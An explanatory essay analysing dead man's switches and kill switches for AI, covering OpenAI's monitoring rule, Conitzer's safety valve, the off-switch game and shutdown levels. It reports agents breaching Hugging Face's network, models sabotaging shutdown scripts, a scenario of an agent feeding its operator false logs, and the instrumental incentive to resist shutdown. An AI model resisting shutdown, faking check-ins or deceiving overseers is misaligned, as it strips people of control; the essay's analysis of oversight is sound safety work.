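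If OpenAI meets both targets, the pause should come within about an hour of the monitoring detecting a problem. If the monitoring misses the problem, there is no limit on the delay. The company requires this monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) when they involve both tools and models at least as capable as its Sol model. In August it extended the requirement to all use of its Astra model with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

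OpenAI's procedure resembles the alarm stage of a train's vigilance control, except that the train's alarm sounds on a timer whether or not anything is wrong. OpenAI's procedure also requires more thought from the person responding, who has to establish that the alarm is false, whereas a train driver can press a button while half asleep.

This burden of proof could have made a difference before the Hugging Face breach. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A dead man's switch would not have helped, because the staff were at work and would have checked in. The alarm was correct, and under the new rule the staff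 would have had to show that it was false.

The rule is weakest when nobody answers the page, because the pause then depends on people who are not there. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said it was working on infrastructure to terminate evaluations if paged staff do not respond within a short period. That would be a dead man's switch whose countdown starts only after an alarm. Axios reports that the company's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If those procedures stopped a system on an alarm without waiting for anyone to respond, they would be a tripwire.

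### Conitzer's safety valve

A dead man's switch also does nothing when people are present but misjudge the system. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people may find it hard to assess whether an AI system is too dangerous to run, and that its benefits may tempt them to leave it on. He proposes a valve that doesn't rely on their judgement and shuts the system down once the system's capabilities reach a certain level, much as a safety valve on a boiler opens at a certain pressure.

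The developer would give the AI system the primary goal of being shut down, and a secondary goal of doing useful work in case it cannot achieve the first. The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that any worrying capability would let the system escape and reach a simple shutdown button just outside. The outer one would be as strong as the developer could make it. For example, the developer could set up a public website that triggers the shutdown when it is visited once. A system that gained unrestricted access to the web could then switch itself off at once. A weaker system could not reach the button and would do its work instead.

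The valve doesn't need a signal from anyone, so it is a tripwire, as Conitzer suggests, though an unusual one because the AI system has a reason to set it off. If every operator disappeared, a system below the threshold would keep running. The design also depends on the developer anticipating the dangerous capabilities and instilling the goal. Conitzer also worries about what people would do after a shutdown. If they just strengthened the inner sandbox and restarted the system, the valve would have achieved nothing. If the valve stayed shut for years, people might come to depend on the system before it found a way to switch itself off.

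### Choosing the interval

With weekly check-ins, a system that goes wrong just after a check-in can run for up to seven days before the switch stops it. That limit holds only if the check-ins stop, and staff who haven't noticed the problem will keep resetting the timer.

A shorter interval reduces the time a runaway system has, but it also causes more false stops. Suppose that people miss 1% of check-ins by accident, and that one miss does not make another more likely. The chance of at least one false stop in a year of weekly check-ins is:

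1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 41%

With daily check-ins, the chance of at least one mistaken stop in a year rises to 97%, and the average year would have three or four. To bring the chance back down to 41%, the staff could miss only about one check-in in 700. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what would be interrupted, because a training run can resume from a saved copy, but a hospital that relies on the model may not be able to wait.

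If check-ins are daily and the system stops only after two misses in a row, the chance of a false stop falls to about 3.5% a year and a runaway system can run for at most two days. Both figures are better than the weekly timer's. The gain would be smaller in practice because misses tend to come together, and a network failure or a long weekend could easily cause two in a row. Petrie would handle network failures by making chip licences valid for days and delivering them by satellite or on storage devices in an emergency.

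The other remedy is to share the job of checking in among several people. The figures below assume three people who check in weekly, each with a 1% chance of missing any given week.

| Who must check in | Chance of a false stop in a year | Compromised people needed to keep the system running | People needed to stop it by staying silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of the three | 0.005% | 1 | 3 |
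| Any two of the three | 1.5% | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 79% | 3 | 1 |

If any one of three people can reset the timer, false stops almost disappear, but one person who has been bribed or deceived can keep the system running indefinitely. Requiring all three to reset it prevents this, but causes frequent false stops and lets any one of them shut the system down. Requiring two out of three looks like the best compromise for most purposes. Petrie recommends a quorum for signing chip licences, so that a thief with one key could not issue them. Ansari describes proposals in which the signers are governments and either a majority or all of them must approve. If approval had to be unanimous, any one government could shut down the others' chips by doing nothing.

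## Whether the analogy holds, premise by premise

The argument by analogy is short. A train stops when its driver's supervision lapses, because a train that nobody controls can kill people. An AI system that nobody supervises could also do serious harm, so it should stop by default too. For this to follow, five things have to be true of AI:

1. People may fail to notice a danger, or to act on it, in time.
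2. Stopping is a safe state.
3. A check-in shows that somebody is really supervising.
4. The system cannot fake or block the signal.
5. Cutting off the equipment stops every copy of the system.

Trains meet these conditions fairly well, except the one about check-ins, which the weight of a driver's legs defeated at Waterfall.

### People may not notice or act in time

According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026), OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI did not publicly link the activity to its own models until four days later. Even people who notice a problem may not stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer may be unwilling or unable to act, that an AI system may have turned the developer's monitoring against the developer, or that people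 may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. A capable system could cause all of these at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

A dead man's switch acts when its operator is absent, but OpenAI's staff were at work when they let the evaluation continue despite the June 27 warning. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, argues in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would lose them business. The same incentive would lead them to keep checking in, which would prevent a dead man's switch from triggering.

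People who use AI agents are often absent on purpose. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and collects their work in the morning. A dead man's switch that stopped the agents whenever their users went to bed would remove the reason for running them overnight.

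The default also matters when people disagree. If a panel of officials can't decide whether a system is out of control, a kill switch leaves it running, while a dead man's switch that needs their joint approval stops it. This is a good reason to make somebody other than the company that profits from the system responsible for the check-in. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggests a similar arrangement in which every data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities each minute to keep operating.

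### Stopping may not be safe

Stopping a train usually delays its passengers, but the harm from stopping an AI system varies much more. A simple model shows how much depends on that harm.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that is considering an action but does not know its value to a human, U. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off. A rational human who knows U will block the action exactly when U is negative. The robot's incentive to wait is:

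value of waiting − the larger of (value of acting at once, 0)

With a rational human this incentive is never negative, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot waits, an informed supervisor allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The incentive to wait is 6, because the robot's best alternative is to do nothing, which yields 0.

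The game assumes that the human is present and that stopping loses nothing. The following calculation drops both assumptions, so it extends the game and is not a result from the paper, though Hadfield-Menell's slides on the same work, *The Off Switch*, do list the expense of turning an agent off among the challenges. If the supervisor is absent and stopping loses c, running yields −2 and stopping yields −c, so stopping by default is better only if c is below 2. If the action is good with probability 0.8, running yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4, and stopping is worse even when c is 0.

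| Chance that the action is good | Informed supervisor present, stopping free | Nobody present, system keeps running | When stopping by default is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +5 | −5 | If c is below 5 |
| 0.6 | +6 | −2 | If c is below 2 |
| 0.8 | +8 | +4 | Never |

With these payoffs, the break-even probability is two-thirds. Above that, a dead man's switch loses value every time it goes off.

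Now suppose a hospital uses the system to decide which patients to see first, and that going back to paper would do a harm of 5. At a probability of 0.6, the hospital would do better to leave an unsupervised system running, at −2, than to let a missed check-in stop it, at −5. The same goes for a power grid that relies on AI to balance supply and demand. If many hospitals used a model that depended on one check-in, a missed check-in would stop it for all of them at once, and none could easily take the others' patients. SB 1047 included a clause on this problem for critical infrastructure, but no method for weighing the two harms.

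The systems people depend on can also do more harm if left on. For example, an AI system that runs a grid can do far more damage than one that drafts emails. If the bad outcome were −40 instead of −20, running unsupervised would yield −10, and the hospital should accept the loss of 5 and stop. So reliance on a system does not settle whether it should stop by default. Its operator would have to estimate both the harm from stopping, c, and the harm from leaving it on. The harm from stopping is probably easier to estimate, because the operator can switch the system off for an hour and see what happens.

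An operator can also reduce c. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for any shutdown. The June 2026 export-control order, for example, took two Anthropic models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A hospital could get through such an outage if it had a simpler backup system and staff who had practised without AI. Otherwise, it would need a dead man's switch that triggers something safer than a halt, much as a cockpit system lands the plane when the pilot stops responding. The switch could, for example, block new or irreversible actions and leave routine ones running.

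### A check-in may not show supervision

The clearest recent evidence on how closely people supervise AI comes from coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

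Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, so it stood to benefit if the human reviewers did badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage, though they knew they were being evaluated. Still, the result is plausible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described "approval fatigue", and the independent developer Simon Willison agrees that the problem is real. Many users also bypass the permission requests, much as Sydney's train drivers wedged a flag stick against the pedal. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

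The off-switch game gives a rough estimate of the value of such supervision. In the example with a probability of 0.6 and free stopping, a supervisor who allows every good action but catches only 13.6% of the bad ones gives an expected payoff of 6 − 0.864 × 8, or about −0.9, which is worse than leaving the system off. The supervisor would have to catch more than a quarter of the bad actions to make the system worth running. Three reviewers who each caught 13.6% would together catch just over a third, but only if their mistakes were independent.

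Users who approve almost every command still reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. Digital Watch reports that experienced users approve fewer steps one by one but interrupt more often when something looks odd. This suggests that check-ins should be rare and ask for decisions that matter. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk at an AI safety event, goes further and proposes that an AI system should teach people what they need to know, and perhaps quiz them, before it accepts their approval for a consequential action. The speaker expected a lot of pressure to drop such a rule because it would slow things down.

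Nitzberg's chips have the opposite problem. A message every minute comes to 525,600 a year, which only a machine could send. One solution would be to let a machine send them under an authorization that expires each week unless a person answers questions about what the system has been doing. This would keep the cut-off fast and require a person to act only once a week, but its value as a safeguard would depend on how good the questions were.

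### The system may fake the signal

A train gains nothing by fooling its own pedal, but an AI system might. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, in a phrase Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that is switched off while fetching coffee won't deliver it, so a robot that plans well enough has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even without a survival instinct. Almost any other goal would give it the same reason.

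Leading models have sabotaged shutdown scripts in controlled tests, according to *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). It is unclear whether newer models do so more or less often.

A dead man's switch is harder to resist than a kill switch in one respect. A system can defeat a kill switch by blocking the shutdown command, but to defeat a dead man's switch it has to produce a valid check-in. If the check-in carries a cryptographic signature, jamming the network would only hasten the shutdown. But human attackers could exploit this too. The Center for Data Innovation warns that attackers could spoof a shutdown order, but with a dead man's switch they could take down the service just by blocking the check-ins.

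Signatures do not protect against a system that persuades the person who holds the key. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while sending its operator false logs. The operator sees nothing wrong and would keep checking in honestly. Axios notes that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

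The off-switch game offers a different kind of protection by removing the system's reason to resist. A robot benefits from keeping its off switch if it is unsure what people want and treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad. But this depends on the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises their result as showing that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfectly rational human leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

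This protection suits a kill switch better than a dead man's switch. The robot learns something about its plan when an informed person presses a button, but not when a check-in fails to arrive because of a network fault or a public holiday. In the game, a shutdown of that second kind is equivalent to an accident, and a robot that expects its action to do good has no reason to allow it. Reviewers who approve 97% of requests weaken the protection further, because their approval also gives the robot little information. A dead man's switch should therefore be secure enough to work on a system that has an incentive to keep running.

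### Copies may be out of reach

A train is in one place, but an AI model can run in many places at once, under the control of different people. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts shutdown mechanisms by level of intervention, from chips and power supplies up to software and network connections. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and may not be the model's developer. An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre, or blocking one internet address or many.

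The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block that user's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator knowing, somebody first has to work out where it is running and who can cut it off. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it may then take several broad interventions at once.

Colgan and colleagues put similar measures in order, with cutting the electricity as the last resort, and explain how each might fail. The last column of this table applies their ordering to dead man's switches.

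| What someone cuts off | Who controls it | Why it might fail | Would a dead man's switch help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials and network access | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts nobody knows about | Yes, if all credentials expire and the agent cannot renew them |
| The model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines | Only for copies that need the developer's check-in |
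| The data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Yes, if the operator is unreachable |
| All network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough | Only if every carrier has one |
| Grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad | Only if it cuts the backup power too |

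In two recent events, on-site power supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, so a weekly timer on the power supply would have to sit between the backup generators and the chips. A dead man's switch does have a legal advantage. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American authorities could not lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity fast enough, but a timer that a data centre had installed beforehand would not need an order on the day.

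Open-weight models are the hardest case, because anyone can download one and run it without a timer. SB 1047 allowed for this by requiring developers to stop only the copies they controlled. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so copies can run in small, inconspicuous places. Vermeer says in Hall's article that a local cut-off may be as simple as unplugging a cable, but a global one would be almost impossible.

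Expiring chip licences would avoid part of this problem, since a chip without a licence stops whatever model it is running. They would not affect chips already sold without the mechanism. *Building an Off Switch for AI*, a talk apparently from late 2023, proposes a legal route instead. Governments would keep a register of advanced models and make it illegal to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model, including an open-source one. Banks and customers would have to check the register, much as employers check work permits, so the state would not have to find every copy itself. Removing a model from the register could cut off its legitimate users and funding, but it would not stop a copy on a criminal's computer.

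Whether a kill switch can stop an AI system depends partly on whether the system can spread by itself. Hetzscholdt wrote in September 2026 that no frontier model could yet complete every step of copying itself, mainly because of identity checks and the difficulty of remaining on a machine. Colgan and colleagues wrote in October that some agents seemed able to move rapidly to almost any device. If Colgan and colleagues are right, a kill switch at one data centre may only make an agent move elsewhere. Even a complete shutdown does not undo what an agent has already done. The Center for Data Innovation points out that OpenAI still had to revoke stolen credentials and rebuild compromised systems after the Hugging Face breach.

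### Whoever controls the reset gains leverage

Even if AI met all five conditions, a dead man's switch would give power to whoever could withhold the check-in. A train driver who lets go of the handle can delay one train, but a government that stopped renewing chip licences could disable, or threaten to disable, another country's hospitals and banks.

The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) argued that American proposals for controls on chips would make users at home and abroad fear that Washington could shut down their computing clusters, and that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same. The order of June 2026 made the fear more credible. Rasser recounts that the Commerce Secretary's letter applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees and, by the company's account, gave no specific details of the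 security concern.

That order was at least dated and signed, and an Anthropic customer challenged it in court within two weeks. An official who controls a dead man's switch can get the same result by not answering a renewal request, and could blame a backlog. Users may find this harder to challenge.

Requiring two of three independent bodies to approve each renewal would help. Lawmakers could go further and make renewal automatic unless an official gives reasons for refusing it and a court agrees. But that would turn the dead man's switch into a kill switch, because the system would keep running if the officials disappeared.
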